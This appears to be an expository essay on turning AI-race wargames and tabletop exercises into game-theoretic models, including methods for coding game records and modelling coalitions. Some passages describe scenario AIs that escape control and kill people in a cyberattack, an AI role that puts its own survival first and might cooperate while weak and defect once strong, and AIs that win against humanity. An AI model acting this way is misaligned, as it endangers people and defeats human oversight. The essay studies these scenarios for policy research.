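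Players survive a crisis in a game, unlike a disaster in the base example. A cyberattack or an accident halfway through can frighten them into an agreement, or convince one state that it has to act before its rival does. In a model with a single choice, danger affects behaviour only through what players expect, but in a game players can also learn from a crisis they survive.

The facilitators describe military action as less common than racing. According to Axios, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the developers' concern about this has grown over time. Their growing concern need not mean that attacks became more frequent between 2020 and 2024.

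### Why players who knew the risks still raced

The companies in these games generally raced and often neglected safety. Many of the players came from groups with an interest in AI risk, so ignorance of the danger is not a convincing explanation.

The base example suggests a different reason. In it, the risk of disaster from one racer is 20%. If A expects B to race, holding back gives A an expected payoff of 8, while racing gives 50 times the chance of avoiding disaster. If only the risk from two racers rises, racing remains better for A until that risk exceeds 84%. A could therefore believe that a mutual race will probably end in disaster and still prefer it to letting B race alone.

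That reasoning may have motivated the teams, but the pattern does not prove it. A team could also have doubted that the danger in the game was serious. Or it could have gambled because the session was nearly over, the team wanted to win and nobody would really suffer if the gamble failed. These explanations have different consequences for a model. A credible agreement could change the choice if fear of the rival was decisive, but it might do little if players did not mind the disaster very much. In that case, the modeller should give the disaster a smaller penalty in their payoffs.

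A facilitator could begin to separate the explanations by asking a team, before it decides, how likely it thinks a disaster is and what it expects its rivals to do. The answers would take a minute to write down, and a modeller could compare them with a payoff table.

### RAND's exercises with a single government

In RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises, all the participants are on the same side. AGI (artificial general intelligence) often means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, though the definition is contested. Participants play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each two-hour exercise has two turns. In each turn, an expert briefs the participants on the crisis, and they discuss what the president should do,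 including options prepared by their fictional staff.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise that closely resembles the situation in race models. In the first turn, the committee learns that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

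The participants often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation. They also identified ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These moves let a state speed up a company without owning it. The base example cannot represent them because it does not distinguish the state from the developer.

The participants' disagreements are even more useful to a modeller. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who emphasized safety were drawn to actions that might give up some of America's advantage to reach an entente with China. Participants also disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, and those who thought it would were more willing to act aggressively.

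These are the quantities Roussel and colleagues call C, the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and W, the winner's advantage. Their model gives each state a single value for each, but in the RAND exercises, people advising the same president disagreed about both. If two states are equally capable, the stakes are winner-takes-all and σ is 0.1, an adviser who puts C at 1 would race whatever China did, while one who puts it at 10 would pause whatever China did. The government's payoff then depends partly on which advisers prevail, and a change of personnel could alter it overnight.

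*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the other published exercise. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government does not know who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, it learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

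What the participants wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter or forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

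The government could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. The participants therefore also looked for actions that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A race model in which both sides know all the numbers cannot represent this problem. The model would need an event with several possible causes and a player who must respond before knowing which cause is the true one. It could then show how much a better way to identify the attacker would be worth.

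RAND's records are in some ways better than those from *Intelligence Rising*. Dedicated notetakers covered every session, and analysts who had watched the exercises later reviewed the notes. Smith and colleagues can therefore report how many runs an issue came up in, although there were only four runs. Participants questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale in all four, and discussed how the public would react in two.

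The notetakers, however, were asked to identify the issues on which decisions depended and the capabilities and plans that participants wanted, rather than to record moves. They noted both stated and implied needs. This suits RAND's purpose of preparing the government for a crisis, but a modeller would also want to know who proposed each action, who objected and what the committee finally recommended.

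The share of government officials also varied a lot between the four *Robot Insurgency* runs. All 11 participants in one run were current or former officials, compared with one of 12 in another and 17 of 50 overall. Comparing such groups could eventually show whether officials choose different actions from analysts, but it is too early to tell from four runs with small changes to the scenario between them.

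The main limit of these exercises is that nobody plays China, so nobody can accept the proposed entente, ask for better terms or pretend to agree. The exercises can show that American officials would consider an offer and what would make them consider it. A modeller who wants to know how China would reply needs a game in which someone plays China.

### Exercises in which someone plays the AI

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the *AI 2027* scenario, runs exercises with a wider range of roles, in which players represent states, laboratories, the AI safety community and the AI itself. In *Robot Insurgency*, by contrast, no person chose the AI's actions. The AI did not communicate with the participants, who had to guess its aims.

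In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one of these exercises. A dozen people sat around a conference table, including people playing a US president and a chief of staff, and one man who represented the whole AI safety field. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. A member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated.

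Before playing, Adler rolled dice to determine what the AI wanted. The result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival before the good of humanity if it had to choose. The dice represent the view, which Adler shares, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as their developers want.

Game theorists usually treat such a roll as a move by chance at the beginning of the game, which gives one player a *type* that the others may not know. The race models of Armstrong and of Roussel and their colleagues represent an unsafe AI as a probability of disaster. If the AI is instead a player with its own type, the danger depends on what it chooses to do. An AI that wants to survive might cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong, which a fixed probability cannot capture.

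The exercise is poor evidence about what a superintelligence would do, though. Adler points out that a real one could probably think of better plans than a human player. In such a game, an intelligent person comes up with the AI's moves in half an hour. Those moves may be enough to expose a flaw in a human plan, but a plan that survives them could still fail against a more capable opponent.

Small changes to the other roles may matter as much. A participant in two further exercises compared their outcomes. In the first, a cautious and competent United States organized an international pause, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it for fear of opposing the United States. In the second, China was the cautious and competent country. It wanted a pause but had less computing power and influence than the United States,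 and the AIs won easily.

These were single games with different players' decisions in each, so they cannot establish how much it matters which state leads, but they suggest why a race model with two identical players may mislead. In the base example, A and B have the same payoffs and are interchangeable. In the exercises, a proposal to pause had quite different prospects depending on who made it, because the United States could offer China a share in the outcome, while China had little to offer a leader willing to take the risk.

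The same participant's account also raises the question of how many players the AI should count as. Copies of one AI model can have different instructions and therefore different goals, and in the game about China, AIs with different instructions often came into conflict. A race model that treated each copy as a player would be impossible to solve. But another participant reported that the five largest AI factions in that game controlled roughly 90% of the computing power, so a modeller could reasonably start with one to four AI players and leave out the rest.

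## Coding a game record and translating moves into a model

The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* listed recurring moves largely from memory. A researcher with a record of each turn can instead code the record, count the games in which a move appears, and work out what the move would change in a race model.

The facilitator and players of one online game have published accounts detailed enough to try the method on. Two people played the United States, and China, Tencent and Alphabet had one player each. The teams agreed to stop most research on more capable AI. Alphabet then broke the agreement, China attacked Alphabet, and the game ended with China dominating the world.

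### Turning a game into records

The researcher first has to decide what counts as one item. Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013), in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, faced this problem with 101 long interviews about economic policy advice. Two coders could find the same idea but mark passages of different lengths, which made it hard to tell whether they agreed. The team had to set where each passage began and ended before comparing the labels.

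A strategy game is easier to divide because players submit their actions turn by turn, so the natural unit is one action by one team in one turn. The player rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a short introduction to *Intelligence Rising*, set four to six rounds per game. At two actions per team in each round, a game with four teams produces 32 to 48 actions, plus 16 to 24 research assignments.

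For each unit, the researcher records:

- the actor;
- the target, if there is one;
- the act, as far as possible in the player's own words;
- who could know about it at the time;
- the reason the player gave, and when the player gave it;
- the facilitator's ruling.

Here are some of the moves from the published game in that form.

| Actor and target | Act | Secrecy | Player's reason | Ruling or result |
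|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Builds up cyber power | Secret | Hard to trace, and China began slightly ahead | Rolls failed in the first two rounds, but China still gained a large advantage |
| China to US and Alphabet | Asks them to share AI know-how in return for responsible conduct | Both targets knew | China was behind and worried about security | Alphabet later turned towards safety research |
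| Tencent and Alphabet to other companies | Press them to stop research on new capabilities | Unclear | None given | Some companies carried on |
| US to Alphabet | Agrees to overlook research on cyber weapons | Private at first | To stop China winning through cyber power | None |
| Alphabet | Researches human-level AI, breaking the agreement | Open | Better Alphabet than anyone else | Succeeded, but AGI needed one more step |
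| China to Alphabet | Attacks its headquarters and servers | Open | To stop AGI, and also to contain the US | Alphabet lost most of its researchers and failed to build AGI |

Even this short table requires some decisions. Tencent and Alphabet acted together, so they need two records with a note linking them. A coder could count China's attack, which used both military and cyber power, as one action or two. Either choice is reasonable if the coder writes it down and applies it to every game.

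The facilitator's ruling needs its own column because a failed attempt is still a move. The facilitator rolls dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success. China's early cyber operations failed on the dice roll, so a coder who recorded only successful actions would have missed them. The secrecy column depends partly on the rules, because each team must make at least one of its two actions public. At most half of all actions can be secret, whatever the players want.

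Two of the most important moves in this game were not formal actions. The United States promised to do nothing, which let Alphabet break the agreement. Earlier, China's player had left out China's promise not to hack anyone while copying out a new draft of the agreement, and the American player, under time pressure, signed it without noticing. A researcher who codes only the submitted actions will miss both moves, so the record needs a second kind of unit that covers what one team said or promised in one round of negotiations.

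The accounts also show why somebody should take notes during play. The American player remembered signing the agreement by the second or third turn, while Alphabet's player described a round of negotiation that ended without a signature. The facilitator reported that the United States later attacked China with nuclear weapons, but none of the players mentioned it. From these accounts, a coder cannot tell whether to record the strike as a move the American team chose or as an event the facilitator added to the story, which would not be evidence of what players would do.

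The stated reasons may be the most useful column. The American player's account partly supports the idea that players who know the risks still race because they want to win and nobody will really die. The player backed Alphabet's gamble on AGI because a victory for Alphabet seemed better than one for China. The player also realized that who won wouldn't matter given a strong enough preference for survival, but chose not to act on this in order to keep the game fun and competitive. A modeller would be wrong to treat that decision as evidence of how a US government values survival.

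### Writing a codebook

A codebook gives each code a definition, examples of what it covers and examples of what it leaves out. An entry for a bloc might look like this:

- **Bloc:** two or more teams commit to choosing their future actions together.
- **Include:** a government and a company agree to plan all their research jointly.
- **Exclude:** a single trade, a shared public statement or a proposal that nobody has accepted.

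Under this definition, the joint pressure from Tencent and Alphabet is not a bloc unless they agreed to keep working together. Another researcher might prefer a broader definition, but readers need to know which one produced the numbers, and they often don't. In *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024) found 200 articles in four leading psychology journals in which people had coded open-ended material. Only 72 came with a coding manual, and only 46 of those manuals were detailed enough.

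Exclusions matter most when two codes are similar. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied the messages people sent to each other or to an AI while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their codebook distinguishes threats to stop cooperating for one round from threats to stop for good. A message that mentions both the next round and continuing not to cooperate counts as a permanent threat. The same distinction would matter if a government threatened to leave an AI treaty, because a rival might accept a short punishment but not a permanent one.

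First versions of codebooks rarely work well. Campbell and colleagues found theirs cumbersome and confusing when they tried it on one interview. They merged or dropped unreliable codes, sharpened definitions and tested each new version on a different interview, 11 in all. The final codebook still had 60 codes, too many for a coder to keep in mind, so coders went through each interview twice, using half the codes each time. But a researcher can also simplify too much. If "bloc", "trade" and "merger" all become "cooperation", coders will agree more often, but the modeller will lose differences that matter to the model.

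### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code the same actions independently and without seeing what happened later. A coder who knows that Alphabet eventually broke the agreement may read deceit into everything it said beforehand. Anwar and Georgalos therefore hid the players' choices and payoffs from the people coding their messages.

Suppose two coders each decide whether 100 actions involve a bloc, with these invented results:

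| | Second coder: bloc | Second coder: no bloc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: bloc** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **First coder: no bloc** | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 of the 100 actions, or 0.85. Coders labelling at random would also agree often, because most actions do not involve a bloc. If the first coder labels 25% of actions "bloc" and the second labels 30%, by chance they would both choose "bloc" in 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of cases and "no bloc" in 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. Chance agreement is therefore 0.075 + 0.525 = 0.60.

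*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Here it is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Similar raw agreement can give quite different kappas. In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026), two coders sorted 137 passages into six categories and agreed on 113, or 82.5%, slightly lower than in the bloc example. But because the coders used all six categories regularly, chance agreement was only 0.222, and kappa was 0.775.

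The problem is worst for rare codes, which probably include some of the moves a modeller most wants to find. Anwar and Georgalos had a code for predictions about what the other player would do. Their two coders agreed on 98.5% of 198 passages, yet kappa was slightly below zero. These figures would result if one coder applied the code to one passage and the other applied it to two different ones. The coders agreed only on passages where the code did not apply. For a rare move such as nationalization, a researcher should report how many cases both coders found as well as the overall agreement.

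Researchers can also inflate kappa, sometimes without meaning to. Conry-Murray and colleagues showed in simulations that this can happen when researchers test agreement repeatedly or add a category for missing data. If the record in the bloc example also contained 100 blank entries and both coders marked them all "no bloc", kappa would rise from 0.625 to 0.684, although the coders would be no better at recognizing blocs.

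If agreement is low, the researcher should look at the disagreements. In the bloc example, the second coder found ten blocs that the first did not, and the first found only five that the second did not. The second coder may have been reading the definition more broadly. The two can discuss those passages, change the definition and try again on actions that neither has seen. When Anwar and Georgalos turned their codebook into a computer program, they similarly developed its rules on half of their test passages and used the other half only once, to evaluate it.

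Campbell and colleagues distinguish *reliability*, how often coders choose the same label on their own, from *agreement*, how often they can settle on one after discussion. Their final scheme had moderate reliability and high agreement. Discussion is useful when one coder knows more about the subject, as may well happen with AI policy. But a junior coder may defer to a senior one, so a report should give both numbers.

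A good kappa also does not show that a code measures what the researcher intends. Two coders could agree perfectly on which companies "neglected safety" and both be wrong, because the players had recorded safety work in their private notes. As a further check, Anwar and Georgalos repeat the main analysis with each coder's labels. If one coder finds that blocs are common and the other finds that they are rare, a modeller should not rely on either figure.

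### Coding talk and action separately

In these games, players often promise one thing and do another. In one typical action that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. A single code such as "agreement" would hide the most important fact, that Microsoft broke its promise. The researcher needs to record the promise and the later research separately and note whether the team kept its word.

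That note should allow for promises and threats that nobody tested. If a government threatens to attack any company that builds AGI and no company tries, the government has neither carried out its threat nor backed down. Anwar and Georgalos handled this by counting a threat only when the other player defected. In the messages they coded by hand, players who promised to cooperate if the other did kept their word in 96.9% of 97 cases. Players who threatened to punish a defection did so in 60.9% of 23 cases. When the computer program coded the same messages, the rate for threats was 47.4% of 19 cases.

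With so few tested threats, changing a handful of labels can shift the result by 13 percentage points. But under both codings, people kept promises far more reliably than threats. A modeller might reasonably have players mostly believe each other's promises but doubt their threats. Promises could be less reliable in an AI race, where the stakes would give players much more reason to break them than the participants had when playing for a few pounds.

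A game record should also code talk separately, because talk can change what players do. In this experiment, people cooperated with an AI partner in 49% of rounds without communication and in 84% when they could chat once before play. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so a researcher who recorded only the choices would see the difference but couldn't explain it.

### Estimating how often a move occurs

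Once the coding is done, the researcher should count the games in which a move occurs, not the number of times it is mentioned. All four published accounts of the *Intelligence Rising* game describe China's attack on Alphabet, but they describe the same attack in the same game, so it counts once. A group that likes espionage might spy on its rivals twenty times in one game, but this is mostly evidence of that group's preferences and says little about how other groups would play.

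A game record can contain far more actions than independent observations. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had language models play a dispute over Greenland and recorded 108,120 actions across 3,604 games, but only eight different models played. For a question about how models in general behave, the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 108,120.

Suppose coders find a move in 12 of 17 games, the number of *Intelligence Rising* games for which facilitators filled in a form. The observed rate is 71%, but another 17 games would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of games and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

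(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 12/17 and n = 17, the interval runs from about 47% to 87%, so the move could occur in anywhere from slightly less than half of all games to the great majority.

A move that never appears in the record could still be fairly common. If it occurred in 16% of games, the chance of not seeing it in 17 games would be 0.84^17, or about 5%. Seventeen games without a nuclear attack therefore rule out only rates above about 16%, at 95% confidence. A modeller should be very careful about leaving out a dangerous move just because no player tried it.

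Both calculations assume that the games are independent, but the *Intelligence Rising* games shared facilitators and drew players from overlapping networks. If this made the 17 games only as informative as nine independent ones, the interval for the first move would widen to about 39–90%, and the upper limit for the unseen move would rise to 28%. If facilitators were also more likely to fill in a form after a dramatic session, dramatic moves will look more common than they were, and no formula based on the 17 games can correct for that.

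Repeating a scenario with new people helps, but only a little if there are few runs. In all four runs of RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise, participants questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale. The Wilson interval for four out of four is still 51–100%, and all four groups faced the same scenario.

To estimate how likely an agreement is to hold, the researcher also has to divide by the number of games that had an agreement, not by the total number of games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI, and that defections from these agreements were common. If six of 43 games had such an agreement and somebody defected in five of them, defection would have occurred in 12% of all games but in 83% of those where it was possible.

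### Using language models as coders

Coding every action in 43 games twice would take people weeks, but language models can do the work well if the codebook is good. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six models used a codebook to classify 198 conversations and reached kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 against the author's labels. The same models reached only 0.68 to 0.81 with an earlier set of rules, and better instructions made a larger difference than the choice of model.

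The author's labels came from one person, however, and people do not always agree. On a harder measure in the same study, three people reached an alpha of only 0.46 before discussing their answers, while the six models reached 0.66 with each other (alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement). The models could still be wrong, because they may share biases that lead to the same mistakes.

For that reason, agreement between models is weak evidence on its own. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, studied tournaments in which models played a prisoner's dilemma and wrote a reason for each move. Claude 3 Haiku, which had played in one of the tournaments, and a version of Gemini Flash coded a random sample of 3,194 of these reasons, noting whether they mentioned how long the game might last and what kind of opponent the player faced. The two models'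 codes agreed with a kappa of 0.79. This shows that the codes were clear to both models, but Payne and Alloui-Cros do not report a comparison with human coders.

Anwar and Georgalos compared a model's coding with human coding. Claude Opus 5 followed their codebook and chose the same label as the final human coding in 85.3% of 286 cases (kappa 0.638). The two human coders had agreed with each other in 83.2% of the same cases (kappa 0.620). The comparison slightly favours the model, because the final human coding was settled after the two coders had resolved their differences. Still, a model that does about as well as a second person would be very useful for coding a large set of games.

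Models can also discuss their disagreements, as human coders do. In *SCALE* (2025), two agents initially agreed on 66.7% of labels for passages about cancer. One labeled a passage about radiation and family support only as treatment, while the other also labeled it as survivorship. The agents then discussed such cases and refined the codebook. Discussion can reveal a vague definition, but later agreement doesn't show whether the agents would have chosen the same labels independently.

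None of these studies coded an AI strategy game, in which a move can depend on a secret deal made three turns earlier. A sensible approach would be to have two people code a sample of complete games and resolve their disagreements, then test a model against the resulting labels. The researcher should use the model for the remaining games only if it matches those labels about as closely as the two people initially matched each other. The researcher should also check rare moves separately, because a model can mislabel all of them and still have a high average accuracy.

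Models may be even more helpful before the codebook exists. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, three models read 40 conversations without a list of codes and marked text covering 90 of the 97 passages the author had marked. They also suggested codes the author had not thought of. A researcher looking for unexpected moves could ask a model to propose candidates and then check each one against the record.

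### From a coded move to a change in the model

A label such as "bloc" or "espionage" does not yet tell a modeller what to write down. The translation depends on what the move does. This rule covers the main cases:

| What happens in the game | What changes in the model |
|---|---|
| A player does something the model already contains under another name | Only the label |
| Somebody outside the player set makes a choice | A new actor |
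| An existing player causes an effect that no listed action has | A new action |
| A player values an outcome differently | A payoff term |
| Somebody learns or hides something | The information structure |
| A player can act earlier, later or again | The timing |
| Players merge, or one takes over another | The player set becomes an outcome of the game |

**Relabelling** is a sensible first step. In many games of *Intelligence Rising*, a company close to the most advanced AI puts most of its researchers on capabilities and leaves safety until the end. In the base example, this move is racing. It raises the company's chance of winning and the risk of disaster, and the model already contains both effects. Doing the research in secret would not change the model, because A and B already choose without seeing each other's choice.

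A **new actor** must make a choice that can respond to the other actors' choices. Adl and Williams describe how Greenland became one. In 1946, the United States secretly offered to buy the island from Denmark for $100 million in gold, and Greenlanders had no say. A two-player model would have covered most of that negotiation. By 2009, Greenland's people had gained the legal right to decide on independence, so they could block a deal between Washington and Copenhagen. Adl and Williams therefore made Greenland a player in their simulation. Similarly, the AI that Adler played had its own goals and could choose when to cooperate.

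Not every actor in a game needs to be modelled as a player. In the published game, the facilitator controlled several other AI companies, which kept developing new capabilities after the main teams had agreed to stop. If those companies would continue whatever anyone else did, a modeller could represent them with a fixed rate of progress. But if Tencent and Alphabet can persuade them to stop, and the companies can refuse an offer that is too poor, the model needs to include them as players.

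China's attack on Alphabet is a **new action** by an existing player, because neither racing nor holding back destroys a rival's ability to race. The modeller has to specify what China gives up to attack, how likely the attack is to succeed and what each side can do afterwards. Some actions, like the signals that RAND's team added to its space model, work only by changing what other players believe.

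A **payoff term** is enough when the players' choices stay the same but one of them cares about something new. After Alphabet broke the agreement, other countries condemned the United States for allowing it. If the American government minds being condemned, the modeller can subtract a number from its payoff whenever it permits such research. The other countries need to be added as players only if they can decide whether to condemn the United States.

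Choosing the number is the difficult part. In the base example, if B holds back, A gets 72 by racing and 50 by holding back. A player in A's position who expects B to hold back, and also holds back, gives up 22. If the player understood the game and believed its numbers, they must value something missing from the table by at least 22. One choice isn't enough to tell whether that is keeping a promise, being fair to B, avoiding a disaster that seems worse than an ordinary defeat, or something else.

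Researchers can learn more from choices made in many different situations. Adl and Williams used the actions of their eight language models to estimate five weights, for material gain, reciprocity, dislike of inequality, respect for norms and consistency with earlier commitments. A similar method could turn coded moves into payoff terms, although their figures describe language models, not governments. All eight models became more aggressive when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion, so a weight estimated under one description of a crisis may be wrong under another.

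Changes in **information** and **timing** often have to go together. Alphabet's player considered researching human-level AI openly the biggest mistake of the game. The openness mattered because China could see the research and attack before Alphabet finished. China could not have responded in the same way without both knowing about the research and having another turn to act.

In the more dangerous version of the base example, two players who choose simultaneously can settle on either both holding back (50 each) or both racing (15 each). If only one races, it gets 45 and the other gets 5. The outcome changes if B sees A's choice before making its own. If A holds back, B prefers 50 to 45 and holds back too. If A races, B prefers 15 to 5 and races. A can therefore expect 50 from holding back and 15 from racing, so it holds back and neither player races.

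Letting B choose later without seeing A's choice would change nothing. In the original version, even seeing A's choice would not help, because B prefers to race whatever A does and both players would still end up with 30. It is therefore worth checking, before adding a turn or a leak to a model, whether any player could use it to make a different choice.

Many moves require more than one change to the model. Another typical action from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' list is for the Chinese government to bribe employees of Western AI companies to reveal secret research. The bribe is a new action, and if it succeeds, it also changes who knows what. If employees can refuse, report the offer or sell false information, the modeller may have to add them as actors too. A modeller can begin with a fixed probability that the bribe works and add the employees' choices only if they might alter the result.

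A **merger or takeover** changes the model most. When the Chinese government nationalizes Tencent in a game, two decision-makers become one, which controls the resources of both. Whether the takeover happens is an important question, and a modeller who starts with a single Chinese player assumes the answer. To leave it open, the model needs an earlier stage in which players can propose, accept, resist or force a combination. Their decisions then determine which players are in the race.

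## Coalitions: when players act as a bloc

Players can also combine without a takeover. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the teams in *Intelligence Rising* typically formed blocs along national lines, with American companies joining the United States and Chinese companies joining China. The facilitators introduced the Chinese government and Tencent (or Baidu) as separate teams and never told them to cooperate, but the two teams still spent most of their turns at the same table, planning their actions together.

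American blocs took more work. The government's players spent the early turns trying to persuade companies to join forces, and the companies often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

By the middle of a game, players tended to set up joint organizations. American companies might work together on AI safety, or a company might partner with the government to develop more capable systems. In these partnerships, the company often kept the final decision on deploying the most advanced AI, while the government provided military protection. Companies and states could also use an action to pool their cyber power against an expected attack, although the attacker could still succeed with a lucky roll.

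The game's design made national blocs likely because it gave each company an obvious partner in its own government. The unity of the Chinese teams may also reflect how the players, who were mostly Western, imagine Chinese companies. Blocs can also cross national lines. In the game whose players published accounts, Tencent and Alphabet jointly pressed other companies to stop research on new capabilities. The record is good evidence that players form blocs, but weaker evidence about which blocs would form in reality.

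### What a two-player model assumes

A model whose players are "the United States" and "China" assumes that the blocs have already formed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explicitly describes the players in its simple model of an AI agreement as "two major states or blocs". Fudenberg and Koh interpret their players as profit-maximizing firms but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The equations are the same in either case, but a country with several labs may behave quite differently from a single firm.

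The games suggest that the choice of players matters. In most, states competed through companies they funded, hired or partnered with. In a large minority, states competed directly, and in some, companies raced each other while governments left them alone.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries, treating each as a single player with a single payoff. A separate paper by Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the labs inside one country. In this model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but they would take 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. A voluntary pledge to go at the slower pace would fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. A government that promises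 another country a pause must therefore be able to impose it on its own labs, which the two-country model assumes it can do.

A two-player model also leaves out who makes decisions inside a bloc. Suppose player A in the base example is a partnership between a company and a government. Both value winning at 100, but the government also counts a disaster as a loss of 150. The table shows how much each partner values A's two choices.

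| | Company: hold back | Company: race | Government: hold back | Government: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B holds back** | 50 | 72 | 50 | 42 |
| **B races** | 8 | 30 | −22 | −30 |

Whatever B does, the company prefers to race and the government prefers to hold back. If the company controls deployment, as it often did in the American partnerships, A races. A modeller who gives A the government's payoffs would predict that A holds back.

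### A race between three labs

In game theory, a *coalition game* is one in which players can form groups and act together. In the simplest kind, each possible group has one value, the total its members can obtain by cooperating. One value is enough for three musicians who earn the same as a trio whatever other bands do, but not for labs in a race, because a lab's prospects depend on whether its rivals have joined forces.

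A race model therefore needs a *partition function*. A partition divides all the players into groups, and the function gives each group a value for every partition that includes it.

The base example needs a third lab, C, to show the difference. Each independent racer adds 0.2 to the risk of disaster, and labs that merge count as one racer. If A and B merge and race against C, they win two-thirds of the time and share the prize equally. A group that holds back while others race still wins one time in ten.

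| Groups | What they do | Risk of disaster | Payoff for each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | All race | 0.6 | 13.3 |
| A and B together, C alone | Both groups race | 0.4 | 20 |
| A, B and C together | Hold back | 0 | 33.3 |

With all three labs separate, the world avoids disaster 40% of the time and each lab wins a third of those cases, so each gets 0.4 × 100/3 = 13.3. After A and B merge, the world avoids disaster 60% of the time. The pair gets 0.6 × 2/3 × 100 = 40, or 20 each, and C gets 0.6 × 1/3 × 100 = 20. C gains 6.7 without giving anything up, because there is one fewer racer. C alone is worth 13.3 in one partition and 20 in another, so no single value describes it.

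If all three labs merge, they have no rival to beat. Racing would reduce their total payoff from 100 to 80, so they hold back.

Whether a lab gains by leaving depends on how the other two respond. A gets 33.3 if it stays. If it leaves and races while B and C continue to hold back, it gets 72. If B and C stay together and race, A gets 20, and if they split up and all three race, A gets 13.3. A does better by staying in both of the last two cases, so the coalition holds if the others can respond in time, which a secret departure might prevent.

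*Stable partitions in coalitional games* makes the related point that a partition is stable only relative to a *defection function*, its term for a list of the arrangements open to players who leave. Suppose A and B can leave as a pair. If C continued to hold back, they would get 72 between them, or 36 each, only slightly more than the 33.3 they each had. If C raced, they would get 20 each. Two labs leaving together therefore have much less to gain than one lab leaving alone.

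### When a merger makes things worse

These results depend on how a merger changes the labs' chances of winning and the danger. If A and B won only half the time after merging, as any single lab would against one rival, they would get 15 each and C would get 30. A and B would still gain a little, but C would gain far more by staying out.

The merged lab might also be faster and more dangerous than either lab was before. Suppose it adds 0.45 to the risk, instead of 0.2, and beats C 80% of the time. The total risk of disaster rises from 0.6 to 0.65, but A and B still gain from merging. Together they get 0.35 × 0.8 × 100 = 28, or 14 each, which is slightly more than the 13.3 each gets separately. C's payoff falls to 7.

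Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, finds the same danger in a different kind of model. Pairs of labs pool computing power, data and discoveries, which raises the value of both labs' projects. Each lab deploys its AI once that value reaches a threshold, so pooling brings deployment forward and leaves less time for safety research. Expected damage rises unless the labs are charged for it. Kapelko proposes an intermediary that arranges such deals, charges a fee equal to the extra damage and spends the money on safety research. The spending could backfire if the research also made AI more capable.

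In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the probability of catastrophe is 75% with three racing labs and 53% with two, which seems to support mergers. With fewer rivals to beat, each lab devotes 11% of its computing power to making AI more capable, instead of 50%. But this comparison also removes the third lab's computing power, which a merged company would keep. Kapelko's model suggests that keeping it could cancel the benefit. A modeller should therefore decide separately how a merger changes the number of rivals and how it changes their speed.

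### How large a coalition can hold

No one seems to have solved an AI race model for the size of a stable coalition. Climate economists have worked on this problem for more than thirty years, and *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews their results. In the standard model, countries first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then choose their emissions as a single player to maximize their joint welfare, while every other country maximizes its own.

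An agreement is *internally stable* if no member would do better by leaving and *externally stable* if no outsider would do better by joining. Economists first used these two conditions to study price-fixing cartels. In the earliest climate models, only two or three countries typically join. With the quadratic costs and benefits that many modellers assume, a stable agreement has at most four members, however many countries there are. A country outside the agreement benefits from the members' emission cuts without paying to reduce its own emissions, so most countries stay out.

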